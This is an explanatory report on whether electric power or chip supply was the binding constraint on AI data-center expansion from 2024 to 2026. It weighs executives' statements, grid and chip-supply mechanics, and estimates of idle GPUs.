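# Did Power Overtake Chips as the AI Bottleneck? The Evidence Behind Industry Claims, 2024–2026

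## What the claim says and what would show it to be true

AI companies train and run their models on specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia designs, and they install these chips by the hundred thousand in data centers. From 2024 on, technology executives said they could get chips faster than they could get the electricity to run them. The claim is that electric power has replaced chips as the limit on how much AI computing can run.

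*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), bluntly calls electricity "the binding constraint" on American computing capacity. It says the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta) cannot power the chips they already own. The bank MUFG (2026) was still making the same point in May 2026. But that month *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued that power had been the most common limit in 2024 and 2025 but that in 2026 the tightest limit was shifting to chip production.

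Whether electricity or chips are the bottleneck affects how fast AI can grow, because developers use extra computing power ("compute") to build better models and serve more customers. Quicker permits, new power lines and more gas turbines would speed AI up if electricity is the limit, but if chips are the limit, they would leave data centers with more electricity than their chips can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, forecasts that neither energy nor chip production will stop the largest training runs from growing at current rates before 2030. The dispute is therefore mostly about pace and cost over a few years, and about who gets the scarce input, rather than about whether growth will stop.

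In economics, a "binding constraint" is the input whose shortage limits total output. Only more of that input would raise output immediately. An input can be slow to arrive and very expensive without being the binding constraint.

### Watts, watt-hours and capacity

A watt measures how fast a device uses electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. Energy is that rate multiplied by time, so a data center that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). According to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate cited by CSIS, American data centers of all kinds used 176 TWh in 2023. That is an average draw of about 20 GW.

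The argument about AI and power is mainly about capacity, measured in watts, which is how much electricity power plants can generate and lines can carry at a given moment. Grid operators plan around capacity because they have to meet the year's highest demand, the peak, when it comes. A plant's nameplate capacity is its maximum output, and its effective capacity is the part the operator can count on at the peak. PJM, the largest American grid operator, covers an area from New Jersey to Chicago and rates the effective capacity of gas plants at 78 percent of nameplate and that of solar farms at 13 percent. Between peaks, much of the system is idle. In Texas, 42 percent of capacity went unused for half of 2024, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). A grid can therefore have enough energy over the year for a new data center but too little capacity to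 supply it at the peak.

Engineers use "load" to mean either a user of electricity or its demand. High-voltage transmission lines carry power from plants to substations, where transformers lower the voltage. A local utility then delivers the power to users.

### From wafer to running chip

Nearly every AI chip begins at TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures the designs of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. TSMC forms circuits on silicon discs called wafers and cuts the wafers into logic dies, the parts that calculate. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory dies that feed data to the logic dies. TSMC then joins the logic dies and memory into one chip, a step called advanced packaging. Its version is called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) points out that output grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps. According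 to CNAS, a new fabrication plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer.

Server makers mount the finished chips in racks. A standard Nvidia rack of the Blackwell generation holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so the building needs liquid cooling, with pumps, pipes and chillers. A building with power and cooling ready for servers is called a powered shell, or a "warm shell" in the words of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Construction takes around two years at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, but Elon Musk's xAI reportedly put up its first Memphis cluster in 122 days.

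*From Grid to Chip* (2026), an engineering survey, places securing power and water in the planning phase, before construction. The grid operator or utility models how the new load would change power flows at peak demand, works out which lines and transformers would overload, and quotes a price for the upgrades. If the developer accepts, the two sign an agreement and the utility starts to build. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, the wait for supply can be up to seven years, according to CSIS. The last step is energization, when the site starts to draw power from the grid or its own plant. A site can be energized before its full grid supply arrives. xAI's Memphis site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, and the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines there rather than wait.

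### The smallest of three quantities

All of this reduces to a simple rule. The number of AI chips that can run at a given time is the smallest of three numbers:

running chips = min (C, P ÷ w, B)

Here C is the number of chips delivered, P is the power available at energized sites, w is the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by everything else, and B is the number of chips the finished buildings can hold. Suppose a company has 400,000 chips, 1 GW of power at 2.9 kilowatts per chip (enough for about 345,000), and halls for 300,000. It can run 300,000 chips, and the other 100,000 sit in storage. An executive could truthfully say the company has nowhere to plug them in, but adding a power line would not bring any of them into use. Adding a hall would, until about 345,000 chips were running and power became the limit.

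The chip itself accounts for less than half of w. For Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak load, Epoch AI calculates w by multiplying the GPU's own draw by three factors: 1.53 for processors, memory and links inside the server; 1.14 for network switches and other computing equipment; and 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The last factor is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the power of the whole facility divided by the power of its computing equipment. The product of the three is 2.44, so a chip that draws 1,000 watts needs 2,440 watts at the site boundary, and a gigawatt can power about 410,000 such chips.

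Recent NVIDIA chips draw more than 1,000 watts. The company's design guide for the GB200 allots 1.2 MW to a block of eight racks with 576 GPUs, or about 2,080 watts per GPU before cooling. Multiplying by Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 for cooling and losses gives roughly 2,900 watts per GPU, or 343,000 GPUs per gigawatt. A newer NVIDIA announcement, *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, gives a similar ratio, equating 4.25 GW at a planned OpenAI site with about 1.5 million GPUs, or some 350,000 per gigawatt.

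Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a higher figure in September 2025, equating 10 GW with 4 to 5 million GPUs, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI and NVIDIA's new AI project requires 4-5 million GPUs*. Such gaps can arise partly from how a gigawatt is measured. Companies often quote IT capacity, the power a data center can deliver to its servers, which excludes cooling and losses. The GB200 guide gives 480,000 chips per gigawatt of IT capacity, 40 percent more than per gigawatt measured at the site boundary. The chip's generation matters even more. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) allows 131 MW for 100,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, or about 760,000 chips per gigawatt. Converting a stock of idle chips into a power shortfall in gigawatts therefore requires knowing which chips they are.

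These are peak figures. Newkirk and colleagues report that servers in long training runs draw on average 70 to 80 percent of their rated maximum. Operators cannot easily use the spare power to run more chips, because servers in a training run speed up and slow down together, within milliseconds, so their peaks coincide. Still, P ÷ w is a less rigid limit than the number of chips in a warehouse. Most totals for the industry also rest on this measure, such as Epoch AI's estimate that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if all ran at once.

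### Five things "power is the bottleneck" can mean

Some people who use the phrase mean that the United States generates too little electricity. CSIS argues this because it finds that effective capacity has been flat or falling since 2010, as wind and solar replaced closed coal plants. On its account, the country has practically no spare capacity, and each new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of effective capacity in the same region. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, is less worried. He argues that generation stayed flat for decades because demand did, and that companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too. He also cites an estimate that data centers could free up 76 GW on existing grids by cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, at the right hours. The two positions are closer than they look, because CSIS counts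 the capacity that is free at peak demand, and the 76 GW is available only to users willing to cut their consumption at those times.

A different complaint is that the electricity exists but cannot reach the site. Works in Progress argues that there is no energy shortage and that the problem is connecting new data centers, and the plants to supply them, to the grid. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) likewise identifies the constraint as capacity where and when it is needed, not total output.

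"Power" can also refer to unfinished buildings and missing equipment. Newkirk and colleagues describe backlogs of several years for transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers, and quoted waits of four to seven years for new gas turbines. A site without a transformer has no power in the everyday sense, but the shortage is in manufacturing, and more power plants would not fix it. Permits are a separate constraint, since a county board that refuses a rezoning or a state agency that delays an air permit for turbines can stop a project that has money, chips and an offer of power.

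The phrase can also be used to persuade. Nvidia markets its systems on the work they do per watt, as in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, and that pitch is strongest with customers who believe power is the scarce resource. In a July 2025 document asking the federal government to act, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, forecast that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028. Claims of a chip shortage can serve a purpose too, as when CNAS uses the shortage to argue against selling chips to China. These interests don't make the statements false, but a statement from an interested party needs to be backed by actual spending.

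### What each reading predicts

The method for sorting these out comes from development economics, where researchers ask which of many problems is holding a country back. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, asks what the evidence must show if each diagnosis is right. According to Harvard's Growth Lab, which applies the method, the usual sign of a binding constraint is that the input is scarce and therefore expensive.

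If power binds, in any of its physical senses, delivered chips stand idle, chip prices and waiting times fall, and buyers pay large premiums for electricity that comes early. If chips bind, powered space stands empty and chip prices rise. The separate readings predict more than that:

| Reading | What one should see |
|---|---|
| Too little electricity nationally | Tight supply at the peak in nearly every region; moving a project to another state gains little |
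| Too few connections where data centers are wanted | Long waits in favored places beside spare capacity elsewhere; developers move, or build their own plants |
| Too few finished buildings or too little equipment | Sites with an agreed connection that still cannot use it; rising prices for transformers and turbines; on-site plants run late as well |
| Permits refused or slow | Projects with financing and power that stop at a local board or state agency; similar projects on time elsewhere |
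| A claim made for effect | Statements that change with the audience; little extra spending on power; chip orders that keep rising |

Some of these signs are hard to interpret. A shortage of grid connections shows up as waiting time and hardly at all in electricity bills, because regulators approve much of what customers pay for the grid and a place in the connection queue has traditionally cost almost nothing. The shortage does affect prices where buyers can pay to skip the wait, but those prices mostly reflect how valuable the chips are. Newkirk and colleagues modeled several ways to power an AI data center across the continental United States and added the value of the computing lost during construction to each option's energy cost. Solar panels and batteries wired for direct current were rarely the cheapest option on energy cost alone. With lost computing included, they were the cheapest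 in 85 percent of locations, or in 55 percent if gas plants could be built faster. A company can therefore have good reason to pay more for electricity that comes early, even if the national shortage is slight.

Rental prices for chips can also mislead. The rising rent of the H100 is a sign of scarce compute, as CNAS says, but rent rises whichever of the three inputs is short, because a rented chip is already installed in a building with power. The price and delivery time of new, uninstalled chips are a better test. Idle chips are an imperfect sign too. CNAS notes that a company that expects to run out of power orders fewer chips, so a company that plans well never accumulates idle ones.

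One company's pile of unused chips doesn't show that the whole industry is short of power. Two companies could together have 500,000 chips and enough power to run them all. But if the first has 300,000 chips and power for 200,000, and the second has 200,000 chips and power for 300,000, only 400,000 chips can run. The first company is short of power and the second is short of chips. They could rent from each other, if contracts and geography allow. Something like this seems to have happened between late 2025, when Microsoft still named energy as its main concern, and early 2026, when OpenAI executives said their own limit had moved from power to chips.

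## What executives said about power and chips, 2024 to 2026

Much of the evidence cited for a power bottleneck consists of remarks that a handful of chief executives made on podcasts, on earnings calls, to Congress and at Davos. They did not all mean the same thing by "power" or "capacity".

### April 2024 to July 2025

In a podcast interview in April 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said his company would build bigger clusters "if we could get the energy to do it". Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* quotes him as one of several executives who want more power than they can get. A cluster is a group of chips that work together, in this case to train a model. In 2024 those chips usually sat at a single site, so he was talking about how much power a company can get in one place, which can be a problem even in a country with plenty of electricity. In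 *Build AI in America* (2025), Anthropic expected a single training run to need a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028, whereas data centers that only serve customers can be smaller and more spread out.

In February 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, complained about chips instead. "We've been growing a lot and are out of GPUs," he said, in a quote collected on the investor Tomasz Tunguz's blog. OpenAI rented most of its computing, so a lack of chips, power or buildings could have caused the shortage, and Altman didn't say which. A month later Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, said that Oracle was still "waving off customers" or giving them later dates, but she didn't specify the cause either.

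Amazon ranked power above chips as a constraint. On its earnings call at the end of July 2025, the company said it had more demand than capacity and that "the single biggest constraint is power", according to the stock-research site TipRanks. It also had trouble with chips "off and on". New generations sometimes came late, and sometimes the company got fewer working servers out of its chips than planned. *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy unleashed a meticulous 8-minute defense of AWS' standing* (Del Rey, 2025) reports that Amazon's shares were already falling when a Morgan Stanley analyst began asking skeptical questions about Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business.

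That same month, Anthropic wrote that infrastructure limits might start to hold back American AI significantly in 2028. Amazon and Anthropic could both have been right, since Amazon had to find power for particular buildings that summer, while Anthropic was estimating the whole country's needs three years later.

### Earnings week, October 2025

Microsoft's executives told investors on October 29, 2025 that the company would be short of cloud capacity for at least another eight months. Foley (2025), in *Microsoft Q1 FY'26 earnings*, called this the main news for customers. Microsoft was still short of capacity in July and October 2026.

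On Amazon's call a day later, chief executive Andy Jassy said AWS had added 3.8 GW of capacity in twelve months and would add at least another gigawatt by the end of the year. Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* quotes him explaining that this capacity "consists of power, data center and chips". Cloud companies count all three together and express the total in gigawatts, so an executive who reports a shortage of gigawatts may be short of chips.

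Jassy then said of the industry as a whole that "maybe the bottleneck is power", a less firm claim than Amazon had made in July. In his next sentence, also quoted by The Stack, he said the bottleneck might at some point move to chips.

### Nadella's "warm shells"

The most famous statement came about two days later, when Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Altman appeared together on the BG2 podcast. Host Brad Gerstner asked whether they agreed with Jensen Huang of Nvidia that there was no chance of a glut of computing power in the next two to three years. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* quotes Nadella's answer at length.

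He said that nobody can really predict cycles of supply and demand. The biggest issue, he said, was power rather than a glut, specifically "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power". A company that couldn't do this might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory", which he said was his current problem. He blamed a lack of "warm shells to plug into" and said, "It's not a supply issue of chips".

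Nadella first said "power," then narrowed the problem to finishing buildings quickly in places that have power. A late grid connection, a missing transformer or slow construction could each leave a company without such a building, or "warm shell." If Microsoft had chips in storage, chips were not its limit that autumn, but Nadella left open whether the company had too little power or too few finished buildings. He was describing only Microsoft's situation. He gave no number of chips and did not say that the United States generates too little electricity.

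The headlines left out most of this. Tom's Hardware wrote that Microsoft did not have enough electricity to install its GPUs, although Nadella had not used the word "electricity" in his answer. Techzine's article *Satya Nadella* called the problem a "power shortage". It also ended its first quotation at the word "power" and introduced the rest with "He added", which makes Nadella's explanation of the word look like a second point. The articles are better than their headlines, since Tom's Hardware explains what a shell is and Techzine's opening paragraph attributes the problem to a lack of suitable data centers.

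The headlines have some basis. Nadella mentioned power first, a building needs electricity to be "warm", and data centers in places such as Northern Virginia do have to wait for grid connections. But anyone who read only the headlines would conclude that the country needed more power plants, when Microsoft may only have needed finished buildings.

Huang's remark that "every data center in the future will be power-limited," which Works in Progress also quotes, has a different sense again. A data center has a fixed supply of power once it is built, so its owner earns more by getting more computing out of each watt. This can be true of every data center even while chips are scarce, because the owner of a full data center that has reached its power limit may still be waiting for chips to fill the next one.

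### January to October 2026

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, made the boldest version of the claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to Fortune, he told Larry Fink of the investment firm BlackRock that the limiting factor for AI deployment "is fundamentally electrical power". He predicted that very soon, "maybe even later this year", the world would produce more chips than it could turn on.

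Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, said on its February earnings call that capacity was the top question keeping him up at night. Tunguz quotes him as listing "power, land, supply chain constraints", without singling one out. By then OpenAI's executives were saying that their own limit had moved from power to chips. Jassy wrote on Amazon's website that AWS had added 3.9 GW in 2025 and was selling capacity as fast as it could install it, but he referred there to "capacity constraints" in general.

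By the summer, the two cloud companies that had talked most about power were talking about it less. On Microsoft's July 29 call (Microsoft, 2026), a Jefferies analyst asked Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, whether the company's capacity constraints had changed. Hood said there were still constraints in the system and cited prices on the spot market, where companies rent computing at short notice, as evidence. She did not single out power or any other input in that answer. Nadella said on the same call that Microsoft had added another gigawatt in the quarter and had cut the "dock-to-live" time for new GPUs by nearly 50 percent over the year in its largest regions. This is the time between a chip's delivery and its first paid work, the delay he had complained about on the podcast.

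Hood also said that if demand fell, Microsoft could slow its purchases of processors, because these have shorter lead times than land and buildings and account for most of the cost. A company that prepares buildings first and buys chips late is more likely to run short of chips than of buildings to put them in.

Amazon's call came a day after Microsoft's. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy raised the company's 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, citing the cost of memory, and said that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 or 2027. According to VectorShift's transcript, the legal notice read at the start of the call also warned of supply volatility, "including for memory chips".

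"We still have demand that exceeds supply," Hood said on October 28, 2026, during the latest round of calls (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Microsoft had spent $45.2 billion in the quarter on data centers and other capital projects, less than the $50 billion or more it had forecast (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Hood partly blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Some of Microsoft's data center leases count as capital spending, so a landlord who hands over a site late can lower the total. Revenue from Microsoft's Azure cloud service beat forecasts despite the delays (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*). None of the three articles explains why the suppliers were late, and the reason could be power, construction or chips.

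Jassy had already said that customers had booked AWS's capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027, according to *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026). *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that he told investors on October 29 that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast. That is about 6,200 chips a day, or 2.25 million a year.

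### Did chips outrun power in 2026?

Unlike most of these statements, Musk's forecast has a date. If it had come true, the number of chips idle for lack of power would have grown during 2026, and buyers would have started to cut orders and pay less for parts.

Early December is a little soon for a final answer, but the evidence so far points the other way. Microsoft was putting its new GPUs into service faster. Parts were also getting more expensive. Microsoft attributed part of its capital spending to component prices, and Amazon raised its whole budget because of memory prices. Those prices are an imperfect measure because phones and personal computers use memory too. Still, it would be odd for cloud companies to pay rising prices for parts they couldn't power. They haven't cut back on spending either. Herrera puts the combined 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta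 at more than $700 billion, and about two-thirds of Microsoft's spending in the June quarter went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. CNAS had already concluded in May that the tightest limit was shifting to chip production.

Jassy's figure of one chip every 14 seconds is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only the chips that Amazon installed. A company could install two million chips a year while others sat unused in a warehouse.

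Some investors still side with Musk. When Musk wrote in the autumn that xAI would have about 1.2 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at its Colossus 2 site by the end of the year, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya replied on November 1 that power was "THE binding constraint" and that few companies really had it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath says power is the real bottleneck in AI, not chips* (2026) took this as an argument for owning power plants. It is fair to ask who will power those chips, since at the ratios for Nvidia's GB200 systems they would need roughly 3 to 3.5 GW, and Musk wrote only that they would be "at" the site, not that they would be running. But the difficulty of powering one enormous site is weak evidence about whether chip supply outgrew power supply worldwide.

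Taken literally, Musk's forecast was probably wrong for 2026. He hedged it with "maybe" and "very soon", though, and it could still come true later.

### How much weight each kind of statement deserves

American securities law lets investors sue over materially misleading statements of fact. Forecasts get more protection if the company labels them as forecasts and warns of the risks, which is why Microsoft opened its July 2026 call with a notice that actual results could differ from its predictions. The law in principle also covers what a chief executive tells a podcast host, but a loose remark in conversation is hard to sue over, and no analysts are there to ask for the figures behind it.

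| Kind of statement | Example | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past figure on an investor call | Microsoft added a gigawatt in one quarter | Investors can sue if it is false | The company picks which figures to give |
| Cause named on an investor call | Jassy: "maybe the bottleneck is power" | Analysts can ask for details | The "maybe" makes it nearly impossible to disprove |
| Podcast remark | Nadella on "warm shells" | Less rehearsed, and often more revealing | No figures, and little legal risk |
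| Dated forecast | Musk on chips outrunning power | Anyone can check it later | An error costs the speaker little |
| Request to government | Anthropic's 50 GW by 2028 | Sets out its reasoning and sources | A larger need makes a stronger request |

The firmest of these statements are about overall computing capacity. From 2025 to October 2026, Microsoft and Amazon repeatedly told investors that customers wanted more computing than the companies could supply. The statements that single out power are less firm. The strongest is Amazon's description of power as the "single biggest constraint", because the company said it to investors without hedging and ranked power above chips and servers. That statement applies only to Amazon in mid-2025.

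### What the speakers stood to gain

A cloud company growing more slowly than its investors hoped has a strong incentive to blame short supply rather than weak demand. Amazon was in this position in July 2025, and Jassy later made the supply argument openly on Amazon's website, under the heading that AWS "could be growing even faster". Such a company also has a reason to blame power rather than chips, because a power shortage looks like the fault of utilities and regulators, while a chip shortage might suggest that the company ordered too few.

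Nadella was answering a question about a glut. Investors worry that technology companies are building more data centers than they will need, which would leave chips idle. By blaming the buildings, Nadella explained the idle chips without conceding that demand was weak. The worry persisted in July 2026, when a Bernstein analyst asked how Microsoft would protect itself against overbuilding. Hood replied that demand exceeded supply, and Nadella said everyone was reading a book about 1873, when a financial panic followed a railroad-building boom.

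Huang has conflicting interests on power. A shortage helps Nvidia sell its chips on work per watt, but customers who cannot plug in the chips they already have may stop buying.

AI developers wanted help from Washington. Works in Progress quotes Altman as telling Congress that energy would limit how plentiful AI can become, and Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI called on the federal government to build 100 GW of generating capacity a year. Anthropic made more detailed requests. It wanted the government to speed up environmental reviews and to lease military and Energy Department land to data-center developers, which would spare them state and local zoning. It also suggested that the government could order utilities to connect projects that matter for national security. Anthropic has a direct stake in this because it rents large amounts of computing, and more power and data centers would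 make future contracts cheaper. Herrera reports that it has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity.

Altman talked about GPUs when explaining a shortage at OpenAI and about energy when speaking to politicians, who can do something about energy. One would expect this pattern if he were choosing his claims for effect. But the two remarks also cover different periods, and a company can be out of GPUs this month and still expect electricity to limit it over the coming decade.

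Musk had products to sell. In the same conversation at Davos, he said that Tesla and SpaceX were each working toward building up to 100 GW a year of solar manufacturing capacity in the United States. Akram reports in *Elon Musk at Davos 2026* that he also said solar-powered data centers in space could become economically viable within a few years. He complained that American tariffs make solar equipment "artificially" expensive to deploy. Each of these positions looks stronger if the ordinary grid cannot keep up with AI. But xAI's gas turbines in Memphis show that Musk acted on the belief that it cannot well before Davos.

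### An interested statement can still be true

Despite these motives, sales figures support part of what the cloud companies said. If Amazon had been short of customers in mid-2025 and had only pretended to be short of capacity, then adding capacity would not have helped it much. In fact AWS's growth sped up as the new data centers opened:

| Quarter | AWS revenue growth over a year earlier |
|---|---|
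| April–June 2025 | 17.5% |
| July–September 2025 | 20.2% |
| October–December 2025 | 24% |
| April–June 2026 | 37% |
| July–September 2026 | 39.3% |

The first two figures come from VectorShift's summary of the calls and the others from Amazon, Fortune and D'Innocenzio. Demand for AI was also rising, so the added capacity cannot explain all of the revenue growth, but the pattern fits what Jassy said. Microsoft's Hood similarly said in July 2026 that Azure had quickly sold the extra capacity it brought online during the quarter. These reports support the claim that supply was short, but they do little to show whether power or chips were the constraint, because revenue would have grown in the same way whichever was short.

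Nadella's admission is also somewhat more credible because it was embarrassing. GPUs are expensive and lose value quickly as better ones come out, so by saying he had chips in storage, he was telling shareholders that some of their money was earning nothing. Amazon's remark about getting fewer working servers than it had planned is credible for the same reason, since it reflects badly on the company's own operations.

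The argument gives more support to Nadella's claim that chips were idle than to his explanation of why. Once Gerstner had raised the possibility of a glut, the worst answer for Microsoft would have been that chips were idle because customers did not want them. A shortage of warm shells was easier to admit. It is reasonable to believe Nadella that some chips were idle, but to want evidence from outside Microsoft about the cause.

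## Chips in storage and finished buildings without power

Nadella said Microsoft had chips he could not plug in, but the company does not appear to have published how many there were, where they were or when this happened. In December 2025, Redmondmag guessed in *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs*, without confirmation from the company, that the chips were meant for Wisconsin and Ohio, where Microsoft had paused construction earlier that year. If the guess is right, the pause was part of the reason the chips could not be plugged in.

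Microsoft's accounts don't show how many of its chips are in storage. Nadella spoke of chips in "inventory", but in accounting that word means goods for sale, and a cloud company's GPUs count as equipment. At the end of June 2025, Microsoft listed $132.8 billion of computer equipment and software at cost, on a single line that doesn't separate servers in use from those in storage.

Amy Hood said much the same on the earnings call of October 29, 2025, a few days before the podcast. CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reports her saying that Microsoft had for years been short of "the space or the power" rather than processors. CIO Dive quotes her as saying that she could not give an exact number for the shortage, but that revenue could have been higher without it.

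Microsoft seems to use "space" and "power" to mean nearly the same thing. On the company's April 2025 call, Nadella said it would be short of power, then corrected himself, saying "I need power in specific places". Hood added that when Nadella talks about being short of power, "he's really talking about data center space". This is the best available evidence of what Nadella meant six months later, and it suggests he meant buildings at least as much as electricity.

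Microsoft's spending gives a rough idea of how many chips could have been in storage. In the quarter to September 2025, Microsoft spent $34.9 billion on capital projects, about half of it on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales database cites prices of $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU for complete GB200 racks. At $45,000, that half would have bought about 390,000 GPUs, or 130,000 a month. The real number must have been lower, because the money also paid for ordinary processors and replacements for old servers. Still, if a few large halls opened a month late, tens of thousands of GPUs could easily have piled up. Hood also said on that call that Microsoft would spend more on GPUs, which suggests it didn't expect the backlog to last.

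### The leases Microsoft gave up

In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had abandoned about 200 MW of data-center leases and projects. On March 26 they put the figure at 2 GW across the United States and Europe, including deferrals, according to DCD's *Microsoft cancels up to 2GW of data center projects, says TD Cowen*. That is enough capacity for roughly 700,000 GB200 GPUs.

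Reuters' *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* reports that TD Cowen's analysts attributed the pullback to an oversupply of data centers relative to Microsoft's demand forecast, and to a decision not to support more of OpenAI's training. OpenAI was turning to other partners, including Oracle, according to Fortune's *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (2025). Neither of TD Cowen's reasons involved a lack of electricity, so Redmondmag was probably wrong to suggest that Microsoft had slowed construction because it couldn't get power.

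Microsoft declined to comment on TD Cowen's February analysis, but said it might "strategically pace or adjust" its infrastructure in some areas. It kept its $80 billion spending target for that fiscal year. In response to the March note, it said past investments had left it well placed to meet current and growing demand.

Hood had hoped that supply would match demand by the end of June 2025, but on the April call she said AI capacity would stay short for longer because demand was growing a bit faster than Microsoft could add data centers. In October she said the shortage would last until at least the end of June 2026.

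The timing only partly supports the idea that Microsoft caused its own shortage by giving up capacity in early 2025. Hood put the lead times for land, construction and fitting-out at two to seven years, so much of that capacity would have opened too late for the chips in storage that autumn. Some of the leases may have been closer to delivery, but the dates are not public. The sites might also have been unsuitable. Redmondmag quotes Nadella as saying that a dedicated multi-gigawatt site for training made sense for OpenAI but not for Azure in the long run.

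The pullback probably made Microsoft's shortage worse in 2026. By then the company had reversed course. Its signed leases that had not yet started, mostly for data centers, rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $329.1 billion a year later, according to BTW Media.

The effect on the industry was smaller because other companies wanted what Microsoft gave up. Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say* reports that Meta was taking over space in the United States and Google was taking over data centers abroad. Each hall they filled held as many chips as it would have for Microsoft.

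### Checking chips against gigawatts

Companies haven't said how many AI chips they have in storage, but one way to estimate the number is to compare the power that all AI chips worldwide would need with the power that data centers can supply to them. If the chips need more, the excess chips are in storage.

Epoch AI calculates its figure of 30 GW for the end of 2025 from chip sales, although its *AI energy use* describes the figure as "total AI data center power capacity". It takes the number of chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold since the start of 2022, multiplies each type by its maximum rated power, and multiplies the result by 2.5 to cover the rest of the site. For the last quarter of 2025, it partly extrapolates from earlier growth. The total includes chips that have been sold but are still in storage.

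The table gives a rough estimate of the gigawatts based on chip counts and power per chip. Nvidia has disclosed that it shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. Amazon reported 1.4 million of its own Trainium2 chips. The table multiplies 700 watts per Hopper and about 500 watts per Trainium2 by 2.5, and uses the 2,900 watts derived earlier for a GB200.

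| Chips | Number | Watts per chip, whole site | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, through October 2025 | 4 million | 1,750 | 7.0 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, through October 2025 | 3 million | 2,900 | 8.7 |
| Amazon Trainium2, through 2025 | 1.4 million | 1,250 | 1.8 |
| All others (the remainder) | | | 12.5 |
| Epoch AI's total | | | 30 |

About 9 GW of this is Blackwell and Trainium2 chips shipped in 2025. The remainder has to cover Nvidia's sales in November and December, its older and China-only models, and all chips from Google, AMD and Huawei. That is plausible but hard to check. Google doesn't publish how many of its TPU chips it buys, so Epoch AI divides about $12 billion in estimated 2025 spending by modeled prices. Epoch's median price for the newest TPU is $12,000, but one research firm estimates $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

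Known errors in the chip counts are large enough to hide a substantial idle stock:

- Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, about 15 percent below Nvidia's own figure. The missing 460,000 GPUs would need 1.3 GW.
- Its first estimate for Trainium2 was 2.5 million chips, 1.8 times the number that Amazon disclosed on February 5, 2026. The excess comes to about 1.4 GW. Since Epoch AI published the 30 GW on January 16, the total probably included these nonexistent chips at first.
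- The multiplier of 2.5 comes from GB200 systems. For the H100, Newkirk and colleagues allow 1,310 watts per chip instead of 1,750, which would take 1.8 GW off the Hopper line.

Some of these errors cancel out. But each is between 1 and 2 GW, so any one of them could hide 350,000 to 700,000 idle GB200s. If all three were in the same direction, they would total 4.5 GW, and the method could miss about 1.5 million idle GPUs. There is no evidence that so many chips were idle.

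Other published totals differ by even more. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, gives a forecast of about 21 GW for the power AI data centers would need in 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives "over 10 gigawatts" for Epoch AI's own chip data in January 2026, probably because that figure leaves out the 2.5 multiplier (30 GW divided by 2.5 is 12 GW).

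The widest gap is with an August 2025 report by Epoch AI and EPRI, the American power industry's research institute. According to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*, the report put US AI capacity at around 5 GW. Ostrovsky writes that data-center power needs have roughly doubled every year. At that rate, 30 GW worldwide at the end of December implies about 23 GW in August. If the United States had only half of that, it would have more than twice the reported 5 GW. The two estimates almost certainly count different things, so the difference is not a measure of chips in storage.

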